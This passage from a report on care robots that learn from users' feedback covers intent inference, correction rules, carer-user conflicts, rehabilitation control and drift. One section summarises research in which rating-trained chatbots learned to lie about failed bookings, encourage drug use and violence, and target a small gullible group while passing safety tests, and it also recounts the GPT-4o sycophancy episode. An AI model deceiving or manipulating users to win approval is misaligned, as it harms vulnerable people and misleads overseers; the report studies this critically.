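Later systems give the user more chance to overrule the software. *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025) uses a threshold to separate intended commands from noise, and returns control to the user when their disagreement with the software exceeds it. In *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), the robot moves in a way that makes its guess about the user's goal obvious, for example by heading clearly towards a box of tissues. The user can then correct a wrong guess early, or stop steering if the guess is right.

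### Comparing a demonstration with what the person could have done

A person can send exactly the signals they intended and still fail to show what they want. Jonnavittula and Losey give the example of someone teaching a robot arm to carry coffee upright whose best attempt spills 75% of it. What the robot infers from this attempt depends on what else it assumes the person could have done.

Under this formula, changing the choice set can reverse the inferred intent. Let the reward be the share of coffee left in the cup for someone who wants to keep it, and the share spilled for someone who wants to pour it out, with β set at 5. If the choice set contains spills of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100%, a demonstration that spills 75% looks like a poor attempt at keeping the coffee but a good attempt at spilling it, and the odds are 12 to 1 that the person wanted to spill it. If the choice set contains only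 75 and 100%, the odds are 3.5 to 1 that they wanted to keep it.

Jonnavittula and Losey prefer that a robot underestimate what a person can do. They prove that, in the worst case, a robot that overestimates the person's abilities becomes certain of the wrong goal, whereas one that underestimates them learns nothing. Learning nothing is much safer when a robot arm moves near someone's face.

People who are trying to teach rarely demonstrate their worst, so the method generates alternatives to their actual demonstrations rather than waiting for them to show their full range. These alternatives would have been similar or easier to give: one has small random errors, one has fewer commands, and in one the commands change less often. The method then looks for a goal that would explain why the person did better than these alternatives.

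In the test, ten students with an average age of 22 used a simple joystick to teach a robot arm three tasks. The researchers made each task hard to demonstrate, such as by adding random movement or making the cup tilt whenever the arm crossed the table. The new method came closer to the intended goal than two existing ones, and the students preferred it. It still needs tuning for each setting, and it could misread a deliberate choice as a limitation. For example, a man might stop the spoon short of his mouth because he likes to lean forward.

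*Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (Sagheb and Losey, 2025) extends the idea to robots that copy behaviour directly. The software treats each demonstrated movement as one of several nearby movements the teacher might have meant, and looks for a simple pattern that fits them all. When twenty people taught a robot arm to play air hockey, the arm hit the puck more often with this method than with three others. The designer chooses how far the software may depart from the demonstration. If that distance is too large, the software smooths away details the teacher intended and can do worse than plain copying.

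*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) makes a weaker assumption about corrections, which is that the new movement was better than the one it replaced, but not necessarily the best possible. The method also assumes that the robot's behaviour was getting worse just before the person stepped in. On 876 corrections from 120 people, what people did after stepping in was especially useful for identifying their goal, and what the robot did beforehand was useful for predicting when they would step in. The results held for people whose corrections were not in the training data. Nobody has yet used the method to update a robot, and its assumption about timing could cause problems with users who react slowly. If someone needs three seconds to reach a switch, the software may treat the wrong movement as the mistake.

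### Making the learning rule more tolerant

Robots that learn during a task often keep one best estimate of what the person wants and adjust it after every correction, but they can adjust it too much. Suppose the person wants a 15-second pause and the robot's current estimate is 12 seconds. Adding 2 seconds after a correction would bring the estimate closer, to 14, but adding 7 would bring it to 19, which is further off than before, and the person would then have to correct the robot in the other direction.

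*StROL*, by Mehta, Meng and colleagues (2023), starts from the condition that each correction must reduce the error:

α²‖g‖² − 2α(e · g) < 0

Here g is the change the learning rule proposes, α is the learning rate that scales it, and e is the gap between the true preference and the current estimate. The term e · g is positive when the change points towards the true preference. For a single number such as the pause, the change meets the condition if it goes in the right direction and is less than twice the remaining gap. In the example, any increase of less than 6 seconds helps.

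The robot doesn't know the true preference, so StROL prepares for many possible ones before the robot meets its user. The designer supplies a list of likely preferences and a model of how people make mistakes. StROL simulates people with those preferences and mistakes, and trains a small neural network to add a correction to the original learning rule so that as many of the simulated people's inputs as possible meet the condition. The correction can be no larger than the change the original rule proposes.

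Twelve people with an average age of 23.5 then pushed on a real robot arm to teach it how to carry a cup past a plate and a pitcher. With StROL, they spent less time correcting the arm, and it ended up closer to the behaviour they were trying to teach. One of the two rival methods ignores any input that fits none of its known preferences. Mehta and colleagues point out that a robot using this method may learn nothing from a person whose inputs are very noisy, which could exclude the users who most need help.

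StROL's performance depends on the designer's list, and in simulations with the wrong list it did no better than existing methods. If its correction were too strong, it would also pull unclear inputs towards common preferences, and someone with unusual needs might be unable to teach the robot those needs. The robot started afresh in every trial, so the study supports learning within one session rather than over months. Researchers have not clearly replaced StROL, which *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) still cites.

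### Who took part in the tests

The papers on these three methods, and on the two extensions by Sagheb and Losey and by Wang and Fitzgerald, report no tests with people recruited because of an impairment. Gopinath and colleagues do not state whether any of their ten participants had one. Participants in the other studies were students, people around a university, or people whose health is not described. Making a joystick unreliable is a reasonable first test, but the difficulty stays constant, whereas a real tremor may worsen with effort, stress or a late dose of medicine.

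*Eye-tracking-Driven Shared Control for Robotic Arms* (2025) has the same gap. The design was intended for people with severe motor disabilities and drew on feedback from that community, but the people who used the physical arm had no motor impairments. The earlier studies with people who had paralysis and spinal cord injuries show that recruiting disabled participants is feasible. Until someone does so for these methods, a buyer should treat the results as evidence that the mathematics works and ask for a trial with the intended users.

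### Who should teach the robot

People without impairments also teach robots inconsistently, so a carer with steady hands may not be a better teacher than a user with a tremor. In *A Human-Centered View of Continual Learning* (Ayub, De Francesco and colleagues, 2024), sixty students each spent five sessions teaching household objects to a mobile robot, which then had to point to the objects they named. Together, the students gave each of the 25 objects between 5 and 18 names, including "Tom" for the glue. Sixteen students used one name for different objects, and thirteen gave the same object more than one name. Some forgot which object a name belonged to, even though the researchers had provided a written list as a memory aid.

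They also differed in how they dealt with the robot's mistakes. Thirty-three retaught at least one object the robot had just got wrong, but only eleven ever retaught one from an earlier session. Reteaching earlier objects matters because some software forgets old lessons as it learns new ones. With the learning method most prone to forgetting, the robot's accuracy fell from 52% in the first session to 26% in the last, while the other two methods finished at 51% and 55%. Students who had programmed robots before did not get significantly better accuracy than the rest, so having a technician do the teaching may not help much.

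*Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment* sets out a plan for a three-visit Georgia Tech study in which carers and clinical staff teach robot arms household tasks by guiding the arms by hand. The participants have no background in robotics or computer science. The study has no results yet.

On the first visit, participants practise breaking tasks into smaller skills and watch videos of an expert doing it. On the second, they teach the robot new tasks. To help them, an AI model gives feedback on their plan, the robot performs what it has learned, and an augmented-reality display previews the movement. On the third, they choose their own tasks. A comparison group skips the first visit so that the study can test whether the training is worthwhile.

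The researchers will measure how well the robot does the tasks and how accurately the teachers predict its performance. The second measure may matter more for supervision, since a carer who overestimates what the robot has learned may leave it alone with someone too soon. But all the participants are care providers, so the study will not show whether the people they look after would have taught the robot the same things.

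In general, the person whose comfort is affected should teach the robot what is comfortable, even if their signals are poor. A carer can teach where the plates are kept, and a therapist can set the exercise. None of them should have to teach by physically moving the robot if speaking or choosing from a list would be easier.

### When the user and the carer disagree

Suppose a paid worker who sometimes feeds the man with the hypothetical robot arm is in a hurry. At one meal, the worker presses three times for a shorter pause and the man presses once for a longer one. If the software pools their presses and assumes that each has a 35% chance of being wrong, the odds favor the shorter pause by 3.4 to 1, and the robot records it as the man's preference.

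Giving more weight to reliable signals makes this worse. If the worker makes mistakes 5% of the time, each of the worker's presses counts as 19-to-1 evidence and each of the man's as 1.86-to-1, so one press by the worker outweighs four by the man. The software has estimated both error rates correctly, but it treats the worker's presses as evidence of what the man wants, when they are evidence of what the worker wants.

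The methods described earlier do not solve this problem. Sagheb and Losey suggest that their method could learn from carers with different levels of skill, but it assumes that all the teachers want the same result. If they want different results, it might treat the difference as noise and smooth it out.

The robot therefore needs to know who gave each piece of feedback and keep a separate record for each person. The people involved should agree in advance who decides each setting. For example, the man could set the pause, within limits set by a therapist who has checked how he swallows. If the worker asks for a change, the robot can pass the request on to him. When someone cannot decide for themselves, software cannot work out who may decide for them by counting presses, because that is a question of consent and law.

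A robot can resolve some disagreements by treating people separately. Stegner and colleagues found that busy staff did not want an alert for every small event, and they note that a worried relative may want more frequent updates. The robot can send each of them the updates they want. But a resident's wishes about how the robot enters their room may conflict with the facility's rules. Staff sometimes bend such rules for a resident they know well, whereas a robot may have to follow them strictly, so the facility has to decide openly on questions that staff used to settle informally. These findings come from one facility, but other care settings are likely to face similar conflicts.

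### Silence, politeness and compliance

Many systems treat a missing correction as a sign that the robot did well. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 60 people who each watched a robot arm put 64 coloured shapes into holes. They could step in at any time and believed they would earn more if the robot succeeded. For half of them, the robot was set to get three-quarters of its attempts right without help, and for the others only a quarter.

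People watching the poor robot did not correct 11.3% of its failures, compared with 2.8% for the good robot. The researchers suggest that people gave the poor robot the benefit of the doubt until it was too late. The exact rates are uncertain because the published figures are inconsistent. If people missed 11.3% of the poor robot's failures, about a quarter of the attempts they left alone should have been failures, but the reported share is 4.1%. Either way, alert adults with a reason to pay attention missed some failures. Someone who is drowsy, in pain or unable to reach a switch will probably miss more.

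For the woman in the invented exercise robot example, silence is very weak evidence of whether a prompt was welcome. Suppose she stays silent after 60% of unwelcome prompts and 50% of welcome ones, because she often doesn't hear the question or loses track of it. Silence then favours "unwelcome" by only 1.2 to 1. If the original software had left the score unchanged after the question she did not hear, the morning and afternoon would still have been tied, and the robot would have tried again the next morning.

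A spoken "yes" can mislead. A person may say it to be polite, to please a spouse or to end the conversation. Someone who follows an exercise video may be complying without liking the exercise or finding it comfortable. Some of these problems are easier to spot if the robot offers a real choice, such as "now or after your tea?", and records who else was in the room. What people say in advance may also differ from what they want at the time. In one senior living facility, some residents insisted that they did not need to talk to the robot, then wanted it to stay and chat once they had used it. Even clear feedback can reward the wrong behavior if what a person enjoys does not help them.

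### When to ask, wait or ignore

How sure the robot needs to be depends on the cost of a mistake. A change is worth making when:

odds that the person wants it > harm if they do not ÷ benefit if they do

Suppose that lengthening the man's pause by mistake is three times as bad as lengthening it correctly is good. Two presses for a longer pause, which give odds of 3.4 to 1, are then just enough to justify the change. Shortening the pause by mistake could bring food while he is still swallowing, so suppose that is 50 times as bad as shortening it correctly is good. Two presses for a shorter pause are then far from enough, although the faulty figure of 361 to 1 would have justified the change.

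He would need seven matching presses to bring the odds past 50 to 1. Waiting until his mouth is empty and asking him is quicker. If his spoken answers are right 95% of the time, a "yes" multiplies the odds by 19, bringing them to about 65 to 1. Questions are a burden, though, so the robot should save them for changes that matter.

The robot should also separate what it does immediately from what it learns. If a movement might mean "stop", the arm should stop at once, even if the movement was probably a spasm. The robot need not learn anything from that stop. The responses below follow this principle for the two invented robots.

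| Signal | What it could mean | What the robot does now | What it learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Feeding arm** | | | |
| Two presses for a shorter pause | A real request, or a spasm | Keeps the pause and asks when his mouth is empty | A shorter pause, if he says yes |
| He turns away from the spoon | He is full, coughing or talking | Stops and backs away | Nothing from one instance; it asks him if this keeps happening |
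| Both switches at once | A spasm | Holds still until he releases them | Nothing, but it keeps a count for his carer |
| **Exercise-prompting robot** | | | |
| Silence | She did not hear, forgot the question or does not want to exercise | Waits, then repeats the question once | Nothing |
| "Yes", but she does not start | Politeness, or she has forgotten | Offers the video once more | Nothing; her husband sees a note |
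| "No" on three mornings in a row | Dislike, tiredness, pain or illness | Accepts each refusal for that day | It may try another morning hour, after telling her husband |
| She says "no" and her husband says "yes" | They disagree | Accepts her refusal for that day | Records both answers separately for the therapist |

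## Choosing a goal other than the user's approval

A robot can interpret every reaction correctly and still do harm if its only goal is to get more good ones. Good reactions, such as the stroking that PARO counts as positive, show what the user approves of, which may differ from what is good for them. The difference hardly matters when a robot learns where to stop a spoon when feeding someone, because comfort is most of the benefit. It matters far more for exercise or medicine, which people may dislike at the time but still need.

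### Approval and benefit in the exercise robot

The designer of the invented exercise robot required it to prompt the woman once a day. Suppose the designer had instead let it choose each morning between prompting her to exercise and letting her skip it. The table gives invented values for both choices on a scale from 0 to 1, where w is the weight the designer gives to benefit.

| Choice | Approval | Benefit | Total: approval + w × benefit |
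|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt her to exercise | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 + w |
| Let her off | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |

If the robot learns from approval alone, w is 0 and it never prompts her. She reacts very well to this, but her legs get weaker. Prompting scores higher only when 0.5 + w is greater than 0.9, so w has to exceed 0.4.

The weight also determines how far her dislike can change the robot's behaviour. With w at 0.5, prompting scores 1.0 and wins. If her approval of the prompts fell to 0.3, prompting would score only 0.8 and the robot would let her off. With w above 0.9, prompting wins even if her approval falls to zero, so no reaction of hers could stop the prompts. The robot can't learn the right weight from data, because the weight is a judgement about how much her health should count against her wishes on the day. A person has to make that judgement and should write it down.

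### When the robot measures benefit badly

The calculation assumes that the robot can measure how much good the exercise does. In practice, the robot needs a substitute that its sensors can detect, such as whether the exercise video played to the end.

Suppose the hypothetical robot can choose its wording from an approved list. One sentence invites the user to stand up and exercise, while another only asks whether she would like to see the video. When the robot uses the second sentence, she enjoys the music and watches from her chair. Her approval is 0.8 and the recorded benefit is 1, but the real benefit is 0. If w is the weight on recorded benefit, the total is 0.8 + w for watching and 0.5 + w for exercising. Raising w adds the same amount to both, so no weight can make the robot choose the exercise.

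A camera that detects standing would be a better measure, but its errors matter too. For the original choice between prompting and letting her off, the general condition is:

w > difference in approval ÷ difference in measured benefit

If the camera misses half of her exercise sessions, the measured benefit of prompting falls to 0.5 and w must exceed 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. If it also mistakes her husband for her on 30% of the days when the robot lets her skip exercise, the measured benefit falls to 0.2 and w must exceed 2. A designer who knows these error rates can compensate for them, but no weight can correct for measuring the wrong thing. A therapist should therefore watch some sessions and compare what happened with what the robot recorded.

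*Responsible Personalisation* points out that ordinary performance measures can hide this kind of harm. A robot that does too much for someone may score well on engagement, compliance and speed while the person loses skill and confidence. Detecting the loss requires separately measuring what the person can still do and how capable they feel.

### Chatbots trained on users' ratings

The clearest experiment on learning from approval used chatbots. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with a small language model whose safety training made it behave well in nearly all of their tests. It talked to users played by other language models, which also rated its replies, in four settings: therapy-like conversations, travel bookings, advice about trying something harmful, and political questions. After each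 round, the researchers trained the chatbot to give more replies like the highly rated ones and fewer like the low-rated ones, until the ratings stopped rising.

At first, every simulated user's feedback rewarded bad behaviour. Within a few rounds, the chatbot was encouraging people who said they wanted to use drugs or commit violence. When its booking tool failed, it told users the booking had succeeded, because they couldn't see the error and rated the lie highly.

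The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic by having most users reward sound advice and only a small group reward encouragement of harmful behaviour. That group's background descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when the group made up just 2% of users, the chatbot learned to recognise them from these descriptions and encouraged their harmful behaviour, while treating everyone else appropriately. It did so even in a version that didn't describe them as gullible. Treating the two groups differently was the only way to get the highest ratings from both.

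Attempts to prevent this had mixed results. Adding examples of safe behaviour did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. It did improve the chatbot's scores on standard safety tests, which could give its maker false confidence. The researchers also had another language model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions they tried was clearly best. In the booking setting, the chatbot's deception changed from lying about bookings to talking users out of making them.

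Standard tests for toxic language and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) showed no difference between the original model and the one that had learned to target 2% of users. Checking conversations like those used in training worked better when the harm was obvious, but usually only the maker can run this check.

The users were simulated, and most conversations lasted one or two exchanges. The 2% figure therefore shows that a model can learn to single out a very small group of users, but it doesn't measure how many real people would reward harmful advice.

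After OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, in April 2025, the model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. In some cases, the model's memory of earlier conversations made the problem worse.

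Before the release, automated tests looked good and the people in a small trial liked the new version, but some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, began to withdraw it three days after completing the release, and later said it should have given the testers' concerns more weight. The small trial relied on ratings, preferences and usage, so it was poorly suited to detecting a model that pleased people too much. This account is OpenAI's own early assessment and doesn't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

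OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and said the company would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That would help with a false booking, because the customer eventually discovers it. It would do less for the woman with the exercise robot, who could remain satisfied for months while she became weaker.

### What applies to robots

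A robot that learns from approval has the same incentive as these chatbots. *Responsible Personalisation*, published in 2026, describes the risk that a therapy robot will avoid difficult but necessary exercises because easier ones keep the patient engaged. The paper draws on workshops and earlier research and does not test this risk in a trial.

The 2% result applies most directly to learning pooled across many homes. If a shared model treats a few dependent users badly, the average ratings may hardly change. A buyer should therefore ask for separate results for the most dependent users.

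A robot that learns in one home can learn behaviour that harms a vulnerable user without identifying her as vulnerable. If its only user rewards it for letting her skip exercise, all of its feedback favours doing so. Williams and colleagues expect that a separate model for each user would make harmful personalisation worse, although they did not test this.

Two differences make robots safer in this respect. First, a robot has fewer interactions to learn from. Williams and colleagues prepared nearly 77,000 opening situations for the therapy setting alone, while the hypothetical exercise robot makes one offer a day and would need more than 200 years to make that many. Second, a robot that can only choose among a few approved sentences has fewer ways to influence someone, though this protection disappears if a language model writes what it says.

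Physical presence could increase the risk. *Responsible Personalisation* cites healthcare research in which people trusted a robot more than a tablet and were more likely to follow its instructions. Other studies it cites found no difference in trust between a robot and a virtual version or a smart speaker. The chatbot evidence gives makers good reason to test whether a physical robot learns to manipulate its user, though it doesn't show how often this would happen. The European Union's ban on some AI systems that exploit vulnerability due to age or disability is another good reason to test.

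### When the robot learns from time spent with it

A companion robot that learns from engagement might count each minute of conversation as a success. Suppose it can either tell another story, which keeps the user talking for 15 minutes, or suggest that she phone her daughter, which ends the conversation after two. It will learn to tell the story. Over time, it would favour whatever makes her reluctant to stop, including behaviour that makes her more attached to it.

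*Responsible Personalisation* mentions an older person in a care home who refused to sleep without PARO, the robotic seal. The case shows how strong an attachment can be, but not that learning caused it, since people also become attached to objects that never change. Learning from engagement could strengthen an attachment whether or not it is good for the person, and make losing the robot more distressing.

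Designers can leave conversation time out of the goal and count the phone call as a success. *Responsible Personalisation* suggests that a rehabilitation robot could instead keep people engaged by showing them their progress towards their own goals.

### Patients do less when a robot helps

Physical rehabilitation has a similar problem. A robot can help a patient move along exactly the right path while the patient makes very little effort. The movement looks successful, but recovery probably depends on the patient's effort.

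In *Robotic Technologies for Hand Recovery After Stroke*, Reinkensmeyer (2026) calls this slacking and defines it as an automatic, slow reduction in effort when movement errors are small. The nervous system tends to save effort without any decision by the patient, so slacking is not laziness. *Review of control strategies for robotic movement training after neurologic injury* (2009) cites a study in which people with partial spinal cord injuries used 60% less energy when they practised walking in a fairly stiff robot than when therapists helped them by hand.

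The usual remedy is "assist-as-needed" control, which gives only as much help as the patient needs to complete the movement. One version steadily reduces the help and adds some back when errors appear. A simple update rule, applied after each movement, is:

next assistance = f × current assistance + g × error

- f is the forgetting factor. At 1, the robot keeps all its current assistance. Below 1, some of the assistance fades after every movement.
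- g sets how much assistance the robot adds for a given error.
- The error is the distance between where the hand should be and where it is.

Suppose lifting a patient's arm takes 40 newtons of force and he can supply 25. The robot first learned to help while his arm was relaxed, so it supplies all 40. If f is 1 and there is no error, the robot keeps supplying 40 and he never has to lift.

With f at 0.9, the assistance falls to 36 newtons after one movement, 32.4 after two and about 14 after ten. He needs 15, so his hand now falls short, and the error adds some assistance back. If g is 1 newton per centimetre and he uses his full strength, the assistance settles at 15 newtons with an error of 1.5 cm, because the rule then removes 1.5 newtons after each movement and the error adds the same amount back. Keeping him working means accepting this small error.

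Wolbrecht, Chan and colleagues (2008), in *Optimizing Compliant, Model-Based Robotic Assistance to Promote Neurorehabilitation*, tested a continuous form of this rule in an arm exoskeleton driven by compressed air. As the patient moved, the software learned how much help the arm needed at different points in space. The learned help decayed mainly at points near the hand, so the robot kept what it had learned elsewhere. To set the rate of decay, the researchers increased it while pilot participants stayed passive, then chose the fastest rate at which the robot could still bring their arms to the target.

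Eleven people who had had a stroke at least six months earlier followed a moving target from side to side. Without decay, the robot ended up supporting nearly the full weight of the arm, however much the person could do alone, even when the researchers had told participants to be active from the start. With decay, the robot gave less help to people with milder impairments, and errors stayed below 2 cm on average. In a separate test, the robot helped all eleven reach targets across a wide area. Participants said they felt in control, so a robot can require more effort without losing the user's approval.

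Wolbrecht and colleagues did not test whether the extra effort improved recovery. Reinkensmeyer, who helped develop the method, knows of only two trials in which robotic therapy did significantly worse than the alternative. In one, an early walking robot did little to prevent slacking, and in the other, a robot moved patients' wrists while they stayed passive. These results fit his view that effort is essential, but two trials are weak evidence.

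More recent trials are inconclusive. *Effect of robotic assistance on upper-limb sensorimotor recovery* (Choudhuri, Solomon and colleagues, 2026) reviews 13 randomised trials that tried to isolate the effect of a robot's physical help. Across the nine trials whose arm recovery scores could be compared, which included 272 stroke survivors, the groups that received more help, or more responsive help, did better by an average of 0.43 standard deviations. The 95% confidence interval ran from about zero to 0.86, and Choudhuri and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence as low.

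That average can't show whether reducing help is better than keeping it constant, because most of the trials made other comparisons, such as help versus no help. The few that compared adaptive with constant help were small, with at most 19 people in each group. The review also excluded trials in which one group clearly had to participate more actively, even though encouraging active participation is the purpose of assist-as-needed control.

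A trial described in *Patient performance assessment methods for upper extremity rehabilitation in assist-as-needed therapy strategies* (2025) has a similar limitation. Twelve stroke patients trained with a robot that gave more help as their hand strayed from the path, and twelve received conventional training for the same length of time. Both groups improved significantly, but the trial did not compare the robot with one that gave constant help.

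Engineers are also looking for better ways to measure the patient's effort. Arantes, Bressan and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of a novel real-time adaptive assist-as-needed controller*, use electrical signals from the muscles to adjust the robot's help. Kim, Moon and Choi (2026), in *Model Predictive Control-Based Assist-as-Needed Strategy*, measure how hard the patient pushes in the direction of the task. They argue that movement errors can stay small even when the patient tries less, because the robot makes up the difference. Their controller therefore has separate settings for the robot's help and the patient's contribution.

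Kim and colleagues tested their controller with an artificial signal, cutting the simulated patient's push to 45% of its normal level. The controller put the person's share of the work at 0.28, compared with 0.54 for a controller with a forgetting factor and 0.60 for one that responded only to errors, so it showed the loss of effort more clearly. The test involved no patients, and showing a loss of effort doesn't necessarily get someone to work harder.

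A robot can also withdraw too much help. The 2009 review quotes a stroke patient who asked, "If I can't do it once, why do it a hundred times?" Success keeps people practising, so if a robot lets them fail too often, they may stop trying and leave it with no effort to measure.

### Other goals a robot could learn from

A designer who doesn't want the robot to depend on approval alone has several alternatives.

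| Goal | What the robot learns from | Main weakness | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | The user's reactions | Rewards avoiding anything unpleasant | Comfort and manner |
| Therapist's targets | The help or difficulty a therapist would choose | Copies the therapist's mistakes | Exercise and training |
| Measured function | Tests of what the user can do | Changes slowly and has many causes | Regular checks on the other goals |
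| Considered wishes | What the user wants after thinking it over | May be hard to establish, or may change | Deciding what the robot is for |

Andriella, Torras and colleagues (2022), in *Introducing CARESSER*, tested a robot that learned from a therapist. Patients at a memory clinic's day centres put numbered tokens in order on a board, and the robot could give seven levels of help through speech, gestures and facial expressions. It learned in four steps how much help to give.

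1. The therapist answered questions about the patient's abilities, then guided the patient through six sessions.
2. The software used this information to build models of the patient and the therapist, and simulated many more sessions.
3. It worked out which goal would best explain the therapist's choices, and used that goal to plan the robot's help. Engineers call this inverse reinforcement learning.
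4. After each session with the robot, it updated the models. If the patient had done better than with the therapist, the robot gave less help next time. If the patient had done worse, it gave more.

Of the 26 people who joined the study, 22 completed it, 12 with mild dementia and 10 with mild cognitive impairment. They worked with the therapist first and with the robot about a week later. The therapist watched the robot and rated its choices on a five-point scale. The average rating rose from 3.51 in the first session to 4.77 in the sixth, with no significant change between the last two sessions.

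Patients needed about 9.4 attempts per session with the robot and 11.6 with the therapist, even though the robot's help was less informative. They found the robot's sessions more mentally demanding but not significantly more frustrating. A robot that learned only from approval might have made the task easier.

One therapist in the study provided the examples, helped design the robot's behaviour and rated the results, so the ratings show that the robot matched his preferences, not that those preferences were best for patients. All the patients worked with him before they worked with the robot, so practice may explain some of the improvement. Andriella and colleagues think this unlikely because patients already knew this type of exercise and often have poor recall. The study measured performance during sessions and did not test whether memory or attention improved in daily life.

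A robot that aims to keep a patient's performance steady gives more help if the patient's memory worsens, and the score may hardly change. A therapist who sees only the score could miss the decline, so the robot should also report how much help it gave.

The robot's goal could instead be to improve the woman's measured physical function, which doesn't depend on the therapist's preferences. For example, a therapist could count how many times she can stand up from a chair in 30 seconds. But if the count falls from nine to seven over a month, the cause could be a cold, a bad night or too little exercise, and the robot can't tell which of its 30 prompts made a difference. If it learned directly from the test, it might also concentrate on standing up and neglect balance. The count works better as a monthly check on whether the daily goal is helping her.

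Considered wishes are what a person wants when they have time to think, rather than how they react when the robot interrupts them. The woman might say after breakfast that she wants to keep walking to the garden, and that the robot should remind her even if she grumbles. The prompts would then serve her own goal. *Responsible Personalisation* similarly distinguishes acceptable influence from manipulation, and treats influence as acceptable if it serves the user's own goals, is open, and leaves the user free to refuse.

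These goals can be combined. The purpose of the exercise would come from the woman's considered wishes, the therapist would choose the exercise, and monthly tests would show whether it was working. The robot could still use her approval to choose the time and wording of the prompt.

### Is it paternalistic to overrule approval?

Adults are entitled to refuse exercise, eat badly and ignore good advice. Few people would accept a television that discounted their choices because a physiotherapist disagreed with them. Giving a disabled or older person a robot that does this treats their preferences as worth less than other people's. Disabled people have long dealt with professionals who were sure they knew best, and it is harder to challenge a robot whose software discounts their choices without showing it than to argue with a person.

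The professionals may also be wrong. The woman's refusal may be the first sign that her knee hurts or that the exercise frightens her. A robot that gives her reactions little weight would then discard some of the best available evidence about whether the exercise helps her. In the invented example, the designer assigned exercise a benefit of 1, but the true value could be below zero if the exercise were causing her pain.

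Even good advice can do harm if a robot keeps insisting on it. *Responsible Personalisation* warns that repeatedly putting inferred needs ahead of stated preferences can change people's expectations about who should decide. Users may feel controlled and lose trust in the robot. The paper also notes that some older people find it infantilising to have a companion robot imposed on them.

One reply is that learning from approval doesn't leave the decision to the user either. If a user refuses exercise on several tired mornings and the robot stops offering it, she loses the chance to accept on a better morning. She never decided to give up exercise, and she may not remember that the robot used to offer it. She would have more choice if the robot kept offering exercise and let her refuse.

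This reply justifies asking her, but not ignoring her answer. A designer can let benefit influence what the robot offers while giving it no weight once she has refused. The value of w then affects only whether the robot prompts her, and if she says no, it drops the matter for that day.

Another reply is that people sometimes ask others to hold them to a plan. If someone asks a friend to get them out of bed for a run, the friend isn't being paternalistic by knocking on their door. The same is true of a robot if the user chose the goal, understands what the robot will do and can change their mind. This reply doesn't apply if a relative or therapist chose the goal and the user just put up with it.

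Neither reply fully answers the objection. Even polite offers can become pressure when repeated, especially for someone who gives in to end a conversation, so a limit on repeats still matters. Considered wishes don't always settle the question either. If the woman asked for reminders last year and now refuses them every morning, her earlier request may still reflect what she values, or it may be out of date. *Responsible Personalisation* gives the example of a person with diabetes who wants to eat many ice lollies, and recommends that users, clinicians and ethicists decide in advance how to respond to such cases.

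The objection is strongest when the user understands the choice and bears most of the consequences. The man in the hypothetical feeding-arm example meets both conditions, so the robot should aim for his approval when it sets the pause between bites, within the limits that protect his swallowing. If he wants to eat quickly and let his food get cold between courses, there is no reason for the robot to weigh that preference against a benefit score.

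The robot should keep offering the woman the exercise she agreed to and accept each refusal. If she refuses on most mornings for two weeks, it should alert the therapist rather than try to become more persuasive. The therapist can then check for pain, ask her what she wants now, and decide with her and her husband whether to change the exercise or stop the prompts.

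## Detecting and limiting drift

Suppose the robot in the invented exercise example records two weeks of refusals and alerts the therapist. The woman's knee may have started to hurt. Someone may have moved the television closer to the microphone, so the software mishears her. An update may have made the robot worse at recognising speech. Or she may have found that a quick "no" sends the robot away, while the robot has learned to give up sooner. The records would look the same in each case, and a robot that learns from them could treat any of these causes as a new preference.

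### Four causes of drift

| Cause | How it looks in the data | A check that can confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| The person changes | Familiar tasks slowly become harder or easier, even with the baseline version | Repeat a task under its original settings |
| The sensors or signals change | Several measurements shift together, often suddenly, and the error remains when nobody is using the robot | Measure an object whose size and position are known |
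| The model forgets old skills | New tasks go well but older ones go wrong, starting just after an update | Run old recordings through the current and baseline versions |
| Person and robot adapt to each other | Results stay steady while the settings and the person's movements both change | Briefly try an earlier setting, with a carer present |

A signal can drift for several reasons at once. *EDAPT* (Haxel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) attributes drift in scalp recordings of brain activity to fatigue, mental adaptation and changes in electrical contact at the electrodes. Mutual adaptation is the hardest cause to detect, because the person and the system each compensate for the other. *Fine-Tuning Strategies for Continual Online EEG Motor Imagery Decoding* (Wimpff, Aristimunha and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a "two-learner problem". *From Neurons to Conversation* (Khajehnejad, Habibollahi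 and colleagues, 2026) adds that changing the speed or accuracy of the feedback can alter a person's brain activity even when the task stays the same.

Most software can misclassify a decline in health as a new preference, because it updates its estimate of what the person wants but treats the reliability of their signals and their range of movement as fixed. Suppose a man who uses a robotic feeding arm leans towards the spoon less because his neck is getting weaker. The software can register this change only as a preference for having the spoon closer.

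### A slow change that passes a daily check

The hypothetical arm moves its stopping point only when the man asks. Suppose its designer had instead let it learn the distance from how far he leans. At first it stops 30 mm from his lips, but as his neck weakens, it stops 0.2 mm closer each day. The designer could limit each update to 1 mm, or the total change from the baseline version to 10 mm.

| Day | Stopping distance | Change since the day before (limit 1 mm) | Change since baseline (limit 10 mm) |
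|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.8 mm | 0.2 mm | 0.2 mm |
| 25 | 25 mm | 0.2 mm | 5 mm |
| 50 | 20 mm | 0.2 mm | 10 mm: limit reached |

The limit on each update never triggers, however long the drift lasts, and the limit on total change doesn't trigger until day 50. Before then, meals seem normal because the arm makes up for the movement he has lost, so neither he nor his carer has a reason to complain. A therapist would want to know much sooner, since the same weakness could affect how he swallows.

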